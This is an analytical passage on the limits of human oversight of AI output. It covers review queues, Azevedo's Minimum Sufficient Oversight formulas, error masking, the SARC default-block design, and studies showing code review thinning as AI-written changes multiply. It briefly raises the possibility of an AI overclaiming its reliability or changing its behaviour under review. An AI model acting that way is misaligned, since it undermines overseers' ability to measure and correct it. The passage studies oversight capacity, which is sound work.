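Suppose the human in the running example can do 275 checks in a 40-hour week, the thousand items arrive over that week, and v is 1. With 220 flagged items, ρ is 0.80 and an item waits 35 minutes on average. Adding the 39 audits raises ρ to 0.94 and the average wait to 141 minutes. The audits cost only 195 in fees, but they make flagged items wait four times as long. The overseer can avoid most of the added delay by leaving the audits for quiet periods, since nobody is waiting for those verdicts.

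Errors that reviewers miss can also add to the queue if the same people have to repair the damage. Suppose a task takes one hour by hand. With AI, it takes 15 minutes of human review, but 5% of tasks later need ten hours of repairs. The average time per task falls to 45 minutes. But if four tasks arrive every five hours, the average wait rises from 2 hours to 5.3, because a single repair holds up everything behind it. If people were already close to overloaded without the AI, the shorter average would outweigh these delays and the wait would fall.

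It makes sense to let more doubtful items through when the queue is long, as in Saketos and colleagues' model. Bartolucci and Vivo show that reviewers should then also spend less time on the items they do check. More errors therefore go undetected in busy periods, even if reviewers behave sensibly. Some decisions also can't wait. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents, blocks an action by default if no human can review it while it is still reversible. This prevents unreviewed mistakes, but the overseer loses the benefit of any good actions SARC blocks.

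### The Minimum Sufficient Oversight principle

When human time is limited, the overseer has to decide where to spend it. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) proposes Minimum Sufficient Oversight, the principle of using the least oversight that meets a quality target and concentrating it where it improves results most.

One of its formulas gives the share of items that people must review. If the AI alone is right with probability a, reviewers catch a share d of its errors, and the target accuracy is T, that share is at least

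(T − a) / ((1 − a) × d).

In Azevedo's example, the AI is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of the errors in the items they review. To reach the target of 80% accuracy, they have to review 85% of the items.

The same reasoning shows how much human time a signal saves. Suppose the overseer in the running example wants 95% accuracy, and reviewers catch 85% of errors and never overturn a correct verdict. The reviewers need to check about 564 items if they pick at random, about 207 if they choose from the items the AI flags, and about 136 if they know which items are hard.

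Azevedo also derives a rule for dividing work between types of task. Unless a separate limit applies, the amount of each type that the AI handles under supervision should be proportional to

a × √(a(1 − a)),

which is highest when the AI is right 75% of the time. The formula sets how much work to delegate, which is different from how closely to review each item. It gives a weight of 0.29 to the hard items in the running example and 0.14 to the easy ones. Taken literally, the AI would handle more of the work it does badly, the reverse of the approval rule. This happens because Azevedo's measure of the burden of oversight grows as the AI approaches perfect accuracy, and it is hard to see why an overseer's costs would do the same. The general advice to review where people will catch the most errors seems sounder than this formula.

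Both formulas assume that the overseer already knows how accurate the AI is on each type of task. Azevedo would estimate this from records of the AI's verdicts before anyone corrects them, because corrections can hide the AI's weaknesses, which Azevedo calls masking. If reviewers caught 85% of the AI's errors on the hard items, they would raise accuracy from the AI's own 60% to 94%. An overseer who recorded only the final verdicts might conclude that the AI no longer needed checking.

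Keeping separate records takes little effort and is worth doing, but the overseer still can't tell which new items are hard. Azevedo acknowledges that the principle treats all items the same if they look the same to the overseer. The model also assumes that the AI doesn't change its behaviour in response to review and that reviewers always catch the same share of errors. Azevedo tested the principle mainly in simulations built on these assumptions. The principle could help an overseer who has already measured the AI's reliability, but it offers no way to get an honest report from an AI that gains from overclaiming.

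### When reviewers run out of time

When AI output grows faster than the number of human reviewers, each reviewer has more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of changes they completed. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the average reviewer had twice the load.

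The company kept up partly through this extra human work, but mostly by shifting review to AI. Humans went from reviewing 89% of changes to 68%, while AI went from reviewing about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that humans commented on fell from 39% to 21%, and the share they approved without comment stayed at around half.

Delays also grew for changes that received human comments. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of these took at least 63 hours to complete. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Delays across all changes fell, but only because more changes were bypassing careful human review.

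Money seems to have been a weaker constraint than reviewers' time. The company's spending on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. That is roughly $19 per change in April 2026, most of it presumably for writing code. The company did not cap this spending, so a business with a tighter budget might face a different constraint.

The thinner review had no visible effect on quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, and they didn't do disproportionately more bug fixing after submitting AI-written ones. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues had no direct record of defects or service failures, and these figures wouldn't include errors nobody had noticed.

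A survey suggests that adding AI reviewers doesn't by itself relieve the human ones. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, where the typical respondent spent 6–10 hours a week on review. Since the arrival of AI-written code, 56% had found it harder to keep up and 22% had found it easier. Most thought AI had made their own reviewing faster and better, but those who used it for review struggled slightly more with the volume than those who didn't, perhaps because people with heavy workloads are more likely to turn to AI.

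Respondents were also much more likely to report an increase than a decrease in how often their reviews were less thorough than they wanted. This matters for the running example, where routing is worthwhile only if people properly check at least 45% of the flagged items. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of human-reviewed changes that received a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. Some reviewers must have read changes carefully and approved them without comment, so the true rate of proper checking could be higher. But an overseer who plans on 220 checks should first find out how many checks people have time to do.
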